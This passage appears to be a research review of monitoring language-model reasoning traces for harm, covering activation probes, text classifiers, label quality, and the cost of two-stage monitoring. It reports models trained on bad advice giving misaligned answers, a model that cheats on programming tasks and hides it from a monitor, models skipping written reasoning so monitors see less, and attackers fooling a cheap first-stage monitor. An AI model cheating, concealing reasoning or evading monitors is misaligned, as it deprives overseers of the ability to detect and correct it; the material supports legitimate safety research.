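| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1% | 50.9% | 55.0% |
| Benchmark's evaluator on the whole trace | 51.8% | 52.0% | 58.7% |
| ModernBERT | 43.6% | 31.9% | 65.0% |
| Predicting "safe" every time | About 43% | About 39% | About 50% |

The probe did best on all three benchmarks. ModernBERT did little better than a monitor that always predicts a safe answer on StrongReject, and worse than that on SORRY-Bench. But it beat GPT-4.1-nano by 10 points on HarmBench, despite having fewer training examples than on StrongReject. ModernBERT's scores also varied widely between training runs, with a spread of 11 points on SORRY-Bench. These results do not show whether small classifiers or general-purpose models are better at monitoring text, and GPT-4.1-nano is a weak example of a general-purpose model.

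The probe also had the highest F1 for the other four reasoning models, though its lead was sometimes smaller. Fifty examples were enough to train a useful probe. With few training examples, a small neural network trained on the same activations never predicted a safe answer, so its F1 was zero.

### When text classifiers match the probe

Chan and colleagues conclude that activations predict the answer better than text does. Their F1 scores support this for all five models, but their other main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), does not. PR-AUC averages a monitor's precision over every level of recall, so it measures how well the monitor ranks the examples and does not depend on one threshold. A monitor that guesses at random gets a PR-AUC equal to the base rate.

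The table compares the probe with the best text monitor on StrongReject. The best text monitor differs from column to column, so the comparison slightly favours the text monitors.

| Reasoning model | Probe, F1 | Best text, F1 | Probe, PR-AUC | Best text, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7B | 69.1% | 52.1% | 73.3% | 58.7% |
| s1.1, 14B | 54.8% | 46.8% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| s1.1, 32B | 75.1% | 66.6% | 83.1% | 76.5% |
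| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 56.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 53.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 58.0% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 61.1% |

The best text monitor's PR-AUC is about level with the probe's for two models and 7 points higher for R1-Distill-Llama. In all five rows, that monitor is StrongReject's evaluator, applied either to the whole trace or to each paragraph. Its threshold suited this task poorly because its developers designed it to judge finished answers, and a poor threshold lowers F1 but not PR-AUC. An operator who reset the threshold using a few hundred labelled traces might close much of the F1 gap for these models, though not for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model.

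The paper's ModernBERT results for R1-Distill-Llama are identical to those for the smallest s1.1 model, including the margins of error. This is probably a copying error, so ModernBERT's real performance on R1-Distill-Llama is unknown.

### What people can predict from a trace

Seven computer science graduate students tried the same task on 60 traces, some after receiving 100 labelled examples to study. Those with examples had an average F1 of 52% and an accuracy of 76%, compared with 57% and 78% for those without. The students with examples also agreed less with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.50). With so few people and traces, the difference in F1 could easily be chance. Neither accuracy is much higher than that of always answering "unsafe", which would be right about 73% of the time if the sample had the same mix as the full StrongReject data.

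In interviews afterwards, the students said they had relied on the length of the trace or on words such as "illegal", but found that these cues were not consistently related to the answer. One spent more than an hour on the examples without finding a strategy. A probe trained on the same 100 examples had a higher F1 than both the students and GPT-4.1, even when GPT-4.1 had the examples in its prompt. The team also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 for the task, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked the training data.

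### Predicting before the reasoning ends

Chan and colleagues then tested whether the probe could predict the final answer from part of the trace. For the 7-billion-parameter model, F1 rose steadily from about 50% with none of the trace to between 75% and 80% with all of it. The team suggests that reliable prediction requires about half of the trace. For the distilled R1 models, performance levelled off.

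The probe's performance also depended on how far ahead it had to predict. With 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, it could predict an answer 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50% to 60%. With five sentences or fewer, its F1 for distant answers was only 35% to 40%.

Probes trained to predict the immediate answer predicted later answers better than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues think this suggests that the early reasoning largely settles the outcome and the later reasoning mostly elaborates on it. The look-ahead probes may also have had less to learn from, because each prompt supplies only one example for a given starting point and distance.

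The F1 of about 50% with no reasoning suggests that the request itself helps predict whether the answer will be harmful. Some requests get a harmful answer much more often than others, and a monitor can use this without learning anything from the reasoning.

### Following the score through the trace

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a probe at every token and studied how its score changed over the sequence, which they call the probe trajectory. They tested seven reasoning models: one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four from Qwen3 and two from Google's Gemma 4. They used WildGuard to label the answers.

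Their probe is more complex than a linear one. In each layer it uses, a small network converts every token's activations into a list of features. The probe keeps the highest value that each feature has reached so far, and then calculates

score at token t = w · max(f₁, …, fₜ) + b

where f₁ to fₜ are the features of the tokens up to that point and w contains one weight per feature. A final step combines the layers' scores into a probability. The score can fall as well as rise because some weights are negative. Suppose a feature with a weight of 2 reaches 1 early in the trace, which adds 2 to the score. If a feature with a weight of −3 later rises from 0 to 1, the total drops to −1.

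Averaged over the seven models and four kinds of training data, the probe that kept the maximum had an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for probes that used only the last token. The single-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the operator's verdict would depend on exactly when the probe ran. The gap in AUC was about half as large (0.96 versus 0.86) for probes trained on the monitored models' own outputs. Chan and colleagues trained on such outputs, which may help explain why their single-token probe worked.

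Three general-purpose models also predicted the answer from the text of the trace, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.88. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on examples and had activations from the user's request as well as the trace. The general-purpose models had only instructions and the text of the trace.

The hardest cases are those where the trace looks safe but the answer is harmful. They made up 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. The probe caught only about 40% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases.

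Some of these traces are less deceptive than the label suggests. In one example, a user asks a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to simulate abusive messages that encourage self-harm, supposedly for research. In its trace, the model plans to write messages that are "realistic enough to be useful" but not harmful. Its answer includes messages urging suicide. WildGuard classified the trace as safe, but a careful reader could have predicted the answer from the plan to write realistic messages.

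The team trained a second classifier on the shape of the trajectory, using measures such as its average, peak, trend and final value. In 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the probe's final score had an AUC below 0.70, and the second classifier raised the AUC in those cases by an average of 0.217. For one Gemma model on the Aegis benchmark, the AUC went from 0.307 to 0.802. A score of 0.307 means that the probe ranked most pairs of harmful and harmless examples backwards, so reversing its output would have given 0.693. Much of that gain came from learning whether high or low scores indicated harm. Where the probe already worked well, the shape of the trajectory added little.

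### Separating the reasoning from the topic

In two 2026 posts on the online forum LessWrong, one author informally tested how much a text classifier learns from the reasoning and how much from the topic. The monitored model was Qwen3-32B with additional training on bad medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learned bad behaviour on one subject also misbehaves on unrelated ones.

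*bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor* put 1,000 legal and 1,000 security questions to the model six times each. It kept only the questions that produced both aligned and misaligned answers, as judged by Qwen3-32B without the medical training. About 54.5% of the remaining answers were misaligned. The paper then trained classifiers to predict from the reasoning trace alone whether the answer was misaligned. These included ModernBERT and a logistic regression on how often single words and pairs of words occur.

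| Classifier or control | AUC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.599 |
| Word counter | 0.591 |
| Labels shuffled within each question | 0.569 |
| ModernBERT, trained only on what the word counter missed | 0.501 |
| Labels shuffled across all questions | 0.500 |

The third row is the important control. For each question, the author randomly shuffled the labels among its traces. Each question kept its original share of misaligned answers, but a trace's label was no longer related to how that trace differed from the others. Anything a classifier can still predict must come from the question.

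An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the model answers one question about painkillers and one about sheep six times each, and five of the painkiller answers but only one of the sheep answers are misaligned. A classifier that scores every trace mentioning painkillers high and every trace mentioning sheep low has an AUC of 0.83. Its AUC would stay the same after a shuffle within each question, because it uses only the topic of the question. A shuffle across all questions would lower its expected AUC to 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that the whole 0.83 came from the reasoning.

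In the real experiment, the topic alone scored 0.569. ModernBERT scored 0.030 higher than that, and the word counter scored 0.022 higher. With a reported uncertainty of 0.008, these gains are probably not chance, but they are too small to be useful. ModernBERT also showed no clear gain over the word counter, even though it can use word order and context.

The same control would show how much of the probe's lead over ModernBERT in Chan and colleagues' results comes from the reasoning and how much comes from a better representation of the request.

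### Reusing the traces

A classifier might fail because the trace does not influence the answer, or because the classifier cannot detect the influence. The sequel, *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*, tries to separate these explanations. The author chose 300 questions and inserted existing traces into the model's output for it to continue from. The author paired each question with two of its own traces, one that had led to an aligned answer and one to a misaligned answer, and with one trace of each kind from other questions. The model wrote four answers for each pairing of question and trace.

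| Inserted trace | Misaligned answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 52.9% to 57.6% |
| Same question, had led to an aligned answer | 54.3% | 50.7% to 58.8% |
| Same question, had led to a misaligned answer | 65.2% | 62.1% to 68.3% |
| Other question, had led to an aligned answer | 70.1% | 67.1% to 73.1% |
| Other question, had led to a misaligned answer | 69.9% | 66.8% to 72.8% |

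Traces that had led to misaligned answers made such answers more likely for the same question. The post's text gives the increase as 7.9%, but its table shows a rise of 10.9 percentage points (from 54.3% to 65.2%), or about 20% in relative terms. The post does not explain the discrepancy.

Traces from other questions raised the rate to about 70% regardless of the answers they had originally led to. The mismatch between question and trace may have disrupted the model, so these rows are weak evidence about whether misaligned reasoning transfers. Inserting a trace may itself also affect the rate. About half of the original answers were misaligned, so if insertion had no effect, the rate without an inserted trace should be about midway between the two same-question rates, but it is close to the lower one.

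The title's claim that the harmful traces "aren't detectable through text monitoring" goes further than the evidence. The author tried a word counter and ModernBERT, but no large general-purpose model. A trace could contain specific bad legal advice that a model with legal knowledge would recognise and a small classifier would miss. The author suggests a linear probe as the next test.

### Tasks where a capable reader fails

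A larger model is not always better at analysing reasoning traces. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for testing tools that analyse traces. They compared GPT-5.2, with and without examples in its prompt, against probes and a word counter. On six of the nine tasks, the best of the trained methods outperformed GPT-5.2 with its best prompt.

The clearest failure was in predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then recheck it repeatedly, so a trace can seem finished many times before it ends. The team kept only points where at least 45 of 50 fresh continuations agreed. They also balanced the lengths of the traces so that a classifier couldn't do well just by predicting that long traces were about to end.

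Probes trained on other kinds of text had AUCs above 0.90 on mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing in the same test. The GPT-5.2 versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict answered "yes" at least 97% of the time, although only half of the traces were about to end. The study's main measure multiplies the share of positive cases identified correctly by the share of negative cases identified correctly, so random guessing scores 0.25 and a monitor that always answers "yes" scores 0.

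GPT-5.2 was competitive or better on several other tasks, and the team tested it only at medium reasoning effort with a few prompts. The trained methods also had examples made for each task. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a later paper that uses five of the tasks, reports the same division between methods trained for one task and general monitors. It also notes that current language models do so well on existing monitoring benchmarks that having one read the trace is often enough.

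These tasks mostly concern how a model behaves rather than whether its answer is dangerous, but the team's labeling method would also improve tests of harm. Chan and colleagues generated one answer from each shortened trace. If a model would comply in 60% of attempts from a given point, a single answer doesn't reveal that uncertainty, and even a perfect monitor would get 40% of such cases wrong. Generating many answers from each point would show whether a monitor's errors come from uncertain outcomes or poor predictions.

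### Influences missing from the trace

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. One common explanation for unfaithful traces is that the task was easy enough for the model to answer without reasoning, so the trace may be a justification for a decision it had already made. If that were the only cause, monitors could rely on traces for hard tasks.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult problems such as medical diagnosis. The researchers counted a trace as necessary if the model gave the same answer less than 1% of the time without a trace. They then added or removed one fact about the patient and measured how often the answer changed. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 50% of attempts when it knows the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not. Then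 at least 10 of every 50 right answers, or 20%, depended on that fact. If only 2% of the traces behind the right answers mention the fact's influence, the monitorability score is 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.1 out of 1.

In the team's experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the trace was necessary, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace can be necessary for one part of a task while another factor affects the answer separately. They expect traces to become reliable only when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what is being monitored. If so, a trace may be better evidence of how a model worked out a difficult method than of why it agreed to help.

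Training can strengthen the connection between trace and answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have a model write several traces and answers for the same prompt, and reward each trace by

reward = (log P(answer | its own trace) − log average P(answer | each trace)) ÷ answer length

where P is a probability and the average covers all the traces for that prompt. The reward is high when an answer is much more probable after its own trace than after the others, so the model learns to write traces that distinguish between its possible answers. A separate penalty discourages it from giving old phrases new, private meanings.

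The team tried this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it from a monitor. Before the extra training, a monitor that read the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, and its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. With equally long traces but no new reward, it caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Anwar and colleagues also report that both text monitors and probes improved at predicting unsafe behaviour in models that had not learned to conceal anything. A monitor's accuracy therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model it monitors.

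### Less reasoning to read

A text monitor cannot use reasoning that a model does not write down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra was able to skip written working in the institute's tests and still solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

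Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link this ability to better pretraining and some changes in architecture. They call their measures imperfect proxies, but expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Monitors that use a model's activations do not need it to write down its reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that some of the company's production monitors already rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

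## Speed, cost and two-stage monitoring

A monitor in production has to process every trace, and nearly all of them will be harmless, so its running cost depends mainly on the volume of ordinary traffic. The cost per trace depends on the monitor's size, how many tokens it reads and writes, and how many times it reads the same text.

### What determines the cost of a check

A standard approximation is that a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token trace, and one with 72 billion needs about 144 trillion. The approximation leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

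A model can take much longer to write 300 tokens than to read 1,000. It can process all the tokens of a finished trace in parallel, but it has to write its output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

Checking a trace repeatedly increases the amount of text a monitor has to process. If a monitor starts again from the beginning after each sentence of a 56-sentence trace, it reads the first sentence 56 times and the last one once. The average is 28.5 times for sentences of equal length, so a 1,000-token trace requires 28,500 tokens of reading. Software can avoid most of this rereading by storing the monitor's intermediate results for text it has already processed.

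Cutting the trace into separate windows also avoids rereading it, but the monitor must reread its instructions for each window. If the instructions are 500 tokens long, the monitor reads 6,000 tokens to cover ten 100-token windows, compared with 1,500 to read the whole trace at once. Li and colleagues report that running existing guard models window by window takes more compute than running ReasoningShield-3B once.

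### One label or a written analysis

The table gives Li and colleagues' measurements for guard models and for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B.

| Monitor | GPU memory | Tokens written per trace | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 14.96 GB | 3 | 0.18 s |
| WildGuard, 7B | 27.00 GB | 18 | 1.49 s |
| ReasoningShield-1B | 2.30 GB | 362 | 4.63 s |
| ReasoningShield-3B | 5.98 GB | 262 | 5.77 s |
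| Qwen2.5, 72B | 135.43 GB | 430 | 55.08 s |

ReasoningShield-1B is more than ten times as fast as Qwen2.5-72B and uses less than 2% of the memory. Most of the memory holds the parameters, usually at two bytes each, so Qwen2.5-72B does not fit on a single one of the team's 80 GB processors. WildGuard's memory use suggests that the team loaded it at four bytes per parameter, which would also have slowed it down.

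A monitor's running time depends on how many tokens it generates as well as on its size. Llama Guard 3 has about eight times as many parameters as ReasoningShield-1B and would perform about six times as many operations on a 1,000-token trace, but it finishes 26 times faster because it generates three tokens instead of 362. ReasoningShield-3B takes only 25% longer than the 1-billion-parameter version, partly because its analyses are shorter.

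At these speeds, checking a million traces one at a time with a single copy of each monitor would take about two days for Llama Guard 3, 54 days for ReasoningShield-1B and 21 months for Qwen2.5-72B. A real service would be faster, because the team took these measurements with a basic software library. For practical use, it recommends vLLM, which is designed for high volumes.

Llama Guard 3 is also much less accurate on traces than ReasoningShield, so its speed does not show that the analysis is unnecessary. A fairer test keeps the base model the same and changes only what it writes. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) did this at NVIDIA with Llama 3.1 8B in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained one version to output only a label, one to reason for about 300 tokens first, and one to write a single sentence of about 15 tokens first. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples for the long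 version and then shortened them for the single-sentence version.

| Output | Time per item | F1, standard safety tests | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.019 s | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| One sentence, then label | 0.026 s | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Full reasoning, then label | 0.051 s | 84.1% | 87.8% |

On the standard tests, one sentence of reasoning worked as well as full reasoning and took half the time. Full reasoning helped more with custom policies, where the model has to apply rules that may contradict its training. Full reasoning may therefore benefit only operators who often change their rules.

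Full reasoning took 2.7 times as long as a label alone. The difference between ReasoningShield-1B and Llama Guard 3 was much larger. Sreedhar and colleagues used vLLM on eight processors, a setup that can process many items at once. Their times are averages under that load, so a single user could wait longer than 0.051 seconds for a result.

They also trained a "dual-mode" model that either reasons or gives only a label, depending on a marker in its prompt. With reasoning switched off, it had an F1 of 84.7% on the standard tests and 85.5% on custom policies, better than the version trained only on labels. Learning to reason seems to help the model even when it gives only a label. An operator could run such a model in label mode and ask for an explanation only when it flags something.

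These tests used prompts and ordinary answers, so the right length of analysis for a reasoning trace could be different.

Training takes additional time, but the operator does it only once per version. In *HarmThoughts*, fully training BERT on the sentence labels took about an hour. Training only a small set of added weights took eight hours for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 17.5 hours for a 3-billion-parameter one. Sreedhar and colleagues found that training on 5,000 examples with reasoning gave about the same result as using their full training set, so a developer may not need to collect many.

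### The price of using a large model

A large commercial model can label traces cheaply. *HarmThoughts* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label 1,018 traces for $22.38, or about 2.2 cents each. This price includes a separate label for every sentence, at about 0.04 cents per sentence. At the same rate, a million traces would cost about $22,000.

Claude read 33.8 million tokens and wrote 0.3 million, an average of 593 input tokens and about five output tokens per sentence. That input is too short to include a typical trace, the taxonomy and the worked examples. The team may have labelled several sentences per request, or the count may leave out text the service had stored from earlier requests.

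The cost of a given level of ability is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 per question.

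The rate may be different for judging harm, because Epoch's estimate comes from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Rates can vary widely even within mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

If the 13-fold yearly fall in prices applied here, labelling a trace as thoroughly as in *HarmThoughts* would cost about 0.17 cents after a year. A company with 10,000 traces a day would pay $17 a day instead of $220, which could be less than the cost of building and maintaining its own classifier. Falling prices therefore weaken the case for small models when volumes are low or the results are not urgent.

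Falling prices make less difference at high volumes, because the monitored model gets cheaper too. If a monitor adds 25% to the cost of running a model and both become 13 times cheaper, the monitor still adds 25%. The progress that lowers prices can also produce better small monitors. A cheaper model is not necessarily faster, so a monitor that has to check each sentence before users see it may still need to be small.

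### Reusing the monitored model's computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared activation probes and a related method with separate classifiers. The task was to recognise prompts seeking information about biological weapons, including jailbreaks. They note that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

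They tested linear probes and a method that retrains a copy of the model's final layer to output "harmful" or "not". The copy takes its input from the layers below, which have already run. The original final layer is unchanged, so the model's ordinary answers do not change.

A probe scores every token, and how these scores are combined makes a large difference. If a probe averages the scores over a 1,000-token prompt, a dangerous passage of ten tokens can raise the result by only 0.01. The team's moving-average probe instead updates its average after each token by adding half of the new token's score to half of the previous average. Its final score is the highest average it reaches. Three consecutive tokens with a score of 1 raise the average from 0 to 0.875, however long the prompt is.

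For comparison, the team trained four separate classifiers costing 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the main model. Costs marked with an asterisk are illustrative because the true values would reveal details of Anthropic's models.

| Method | Added cost | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe using a plain average | 0.1%* | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe using a moving average | 0.1%* | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
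| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | Slightly better than the 25% classifier |

The performance measure covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the low end, where a production monitor has to operate. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance. The added question is whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and it requires more computation because the main model has to process the extra text.

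A probe or retrained layer can also save time, because it can produce its score while the main model is still writing. A separate classifier has to process each new piece of text after the main model has written it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, extended this work from prompts to whole exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

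In a test on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the new probe missed about 1.4% of harmful exchanges, almost matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The team set both monitors to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat, but the probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Averaging their scores worked better than either monitor alone, probably because the two tended to make different mistakes.

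Both Anthropic studies tested jailbreak detection, not detection of harmful content in reasoning traces. A trace may discuss a dangerous request at length before refusing it, and a probe trained on prompts or whole exchanges could mistake that discussion for harm. The compute figures should carry over to reasoning traces better than the accuracy figures, because a probe does the same arithmetic on every token.

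### When harmful traces are rare

A monitor's low cost can be misleading if the monitor flags more traces than anyone can check. Suppose a service produces a million traces, 1,000 (0.1%) of them harmful, and monitors them with the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard, the most accurate guard model on traces in TRACE. Wu and colleagues found that this model wrongly flags 15.77% of safe traces and misses 13.65% of unsafe ones.

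| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 864 | 157,542 | 158,406 |
| Not flagged | 136 | 841,458 | 841,594 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About one flag in 183 is correct, a precision of about 0.5% (864 ÷ 158,406). At one minute per flag, a person would need 2,640 hours to check them all. The same error rates give a precision of 82% on TRACE, where 46% of traces are unsafe.

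To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the monitor could raise only 864 false alarms, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 15.77% to less than 0.09%.

The real number of false alarms would probably be lower than in this example. TRACE has more safe traces than safe prompts, so some of its safe traces must respond to unsafe prompts, and these are easier to mistake for harmful ones than traces about recipes or spreadsheets. But even with a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would raise 9,990 false alarms, and its precision would be only 8%. An operator needs to measure the false positive rate on its own traffic.

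### The cost of two stages

Two-stage monitoring deals with these false alarms by sending only the flagged traces to a more accurate monitor. Suppose the cheap monitor costs c₁ per trace, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one flags a share p of n traces. The total cost is n × c₁ + p × n × c₂. Dividing by n gives the average cost per trace:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In the example, p is 158,406 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.16. If the expensive monitor costs 2.2 cents per trace, as in *HarmThoughts*, checking the flagged traces costs about $3,500, plus the cost of running the cheap monitor. Running the expensive monitor on every trace would cost $22,000. Two stages cost less whenever c₁ is less than (1 − p) × c₂.

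Under this formula, the larger c₁ is, the more an operator saves by making the cheap monitor cheaper. If c₁ is already small, doing so saves little, but halving the monitor's false alarms nearly halves the total cost.

Results from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* fit the formula well. In one system, the cheap monitor cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the expensive monitor's cost, with 77% of that total coming from the cheap monitor, as the paper reports. The final system replaced the cheap monitor with a probe that cost almost nothing and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The formula puts its cost at about an eighth of the first system's, which also matches the paper.

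The final system cost about one-fortieth as much as Anthropic's earlier single classifier, partly because the classifiers themselves had improved. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. People who spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

Two stages can also reduce delays, since most traces go through only the first monitor. If the first check took 0.18 seconds, the second took 4.63 seconds, and 16% of traces were flagged (p = 0.16), the average delay would be 0.9 seconds. But users whose traces were flagged would wait 4.81 seconds, much longer than the average.

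### What the second stage cannot recover

The expensive monitor never receives the 136 harmful traces that the cheap one missed. Even if it made no mistakes, the system would still catch only 864 of the 1,000. In general,

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the cheap monitor's recall and r₂ is the share of the harmful traces it passes on that the expensive monitor also flags. Since r₂ cannot exceed 1, overall recall can never be higher than r₁.

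The next table compares four ways of monitoring the same million traces. The first two rows use YuFeng-XGuard's error rates for the cheap monitor, and the other figures are invented. The expensive monitor catches 95% of harmful traces and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, whether or not the cheap monitor has flagged them. The cheap monitor costs 5% as much as the expensive one. In the third row, the cheap monitor's threshold is lower, so it catches 98% of harmful traces but flags 30% of harmless ones.

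| Arrangement | Relative cost | Harmful traces caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor only | 0.05 | 864 | 157,542 |
| Two stages | 0.21 | 820 | 1,575 |
| Two stages, lower threshold | 0.35 | 931 | 2,997 |
| Expensive monitor only | 1.00 | 950 | 9,990 |

Adding the expensive monitor raises precision from 0.5% to 34%, but the system catches 44 fewer harmful traces. Lowering the first-stage threshold lets the two-stage system catch 111 more, at about 1.7 times the cost. A first stage should therefore flag much more than a monitor working alone would, because its false alarms only trigger a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* takes this approach, setting the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

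In the table, two stages also produce fewer false alarms than the expensive monitor alone, because a false alarm requires both monitors to flag the same harmless trace. The earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit, in that some two-stage systems performed slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The benefit shrinks if both monitors tend to misclassify the same harmless traces, as they might if they were trained on the same labels.

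An operator can look for harmful traces that the cheap monitor missed by sending a random sample of unflagged traces to the expensive monitor. In the example, however, only about one unflagged trace in 6,200 is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than two harmful traces on average. That would give only a rough estimate of how much the cheap monitor misses.

Attackers make this weakness more serious. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who can get the weak monitor to score a prompt as safe with high confidence will never face the strong one. Their study did not test attacks designed for its own probes, so its results may overstate how well a probe would work as the first stage against such an attacker. Running a different low-compute monitor alongside the probe, and sending anything either one flags to the strong monitor, could make these attacks harder but would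 also increase c₁ and p.

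## What the labels can and cannot show

A monitor's benchmark score measures how often it agrees with the labels. Using that score to estimate how well the monitor would work in practice assumes that the labels are right, the test traces resemble real ones, and the operator shares the benchmark's definition of harm.

### When labels are wrong

About 8% of machine-made labels may be wrong. The three language models that labelled the ReasoningShield training set matched human labels 92.3% of the time in the pilot study. For TRACE, where safe and unsafe labels are almost equally common, the kappa of 0.84 also corresponds to roughly 92% agreement with people.

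Suppose that 80 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that two monitors take the test.

| Monitor | Traces judged correctly | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 92% |
| Repeats 60 of the 80 labelling mistakes and makes no others | 940 | 98% |

The worse monitor scores six points higher, which can easily happen when the same models label both the training and test data, because a classifier can learn those models' labeling tendencies along with the task.

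Some of the 8% will be human mistakes, since people also disagree about these traces. Even if the labels were wrong on all 8%, correcting them would change a monitor's accuracy by at most 8 points and the gap between two monitors by at most 16. Labelling mistakes could therefore explain YuFeng-XGuard's 1.7-point F1 lead over PolyGuard on TRACE, but almost certainly not its 34-point lead over Llama Guard 4.

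*HarmThoughts* is more exposed to this problem because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both the training and the test sentences. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on those labels matched Claude on 77% of test sentences. It is unknown how often Claude matches people on the same sentences. If it did so on 80% of them, the Llama model could match people on anywhere from 57%, if it disagreed with Claude only where Claude was right, to 97%, if it corrected all of Claude's mistakes. Training can average out random mistakes, so a model can become more accurate than its labels, but it will tend to learn any mistake that Claude makes consistently.

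The published check on Claude's labels compares proportions that would stay the same if those labels were shuffled at random among all the sentences, so it does not narrow this range. A better check would have Claude label the 691 sentences that people labelled, leaving each trace out of the worked examples while Claude labels its sentences. At the dataset's average price per sentence, this would cost about 27 cents.

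The same uncertainty affects a comparison in *HarmThoughts* between small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones at labelling sentences. The fine-tuned Llama model had a macro-F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models that the team prompted to do the same task. Gemini had worked examples in its prompt, but the Llama model had learned from thousands of Claude's labels. Its lead therefore reflects both skill at the task and familiarity with how Claude assigns labels, and only a test on human labels could separate the two.

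Some errors come from preparing the text. In one human-labelled example, about a request for fake identification, the software that split the trace left roughly 30 sentences as one. This block covers how officials detect forgeries, what could happen to the forger and how to avoid getting caught, but it has only one label, domain knowledge elicitation.

Li and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having people label the whole test set. If ReasoningShield-3B learned a systematic error from the models that labelled its training data, the error would lower its test score unless the human labellers made it too. But the team dropped traces on which no two researchers agreed, so the test leaves out some of the most ambiguous cases. They did not publish how many they dropped.

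### Traces missing from the test

*HarmThoughts* started from 4,358 traces and discarded the 2,341 that ReasoningShield's labels marked as safe, so even its harmless sentences come from traces that are at least partly harmful. A classifier's false positive rate on those sentences is weak evidence of how often it would flag ordinary requests, such as those for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet.

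This would be easy to test with the discarded traces. The full ReasoningShield training set includes 1,061 safe traces written in response to ordinary Alpaca instructions. Anyone could run a classifier trained on *HarmThoughts* over these and count the harmful labels, nearly all of which would be false alarms. The result would be only a rough guide to real traffic, because a language model wrote the Alpaca instructions.

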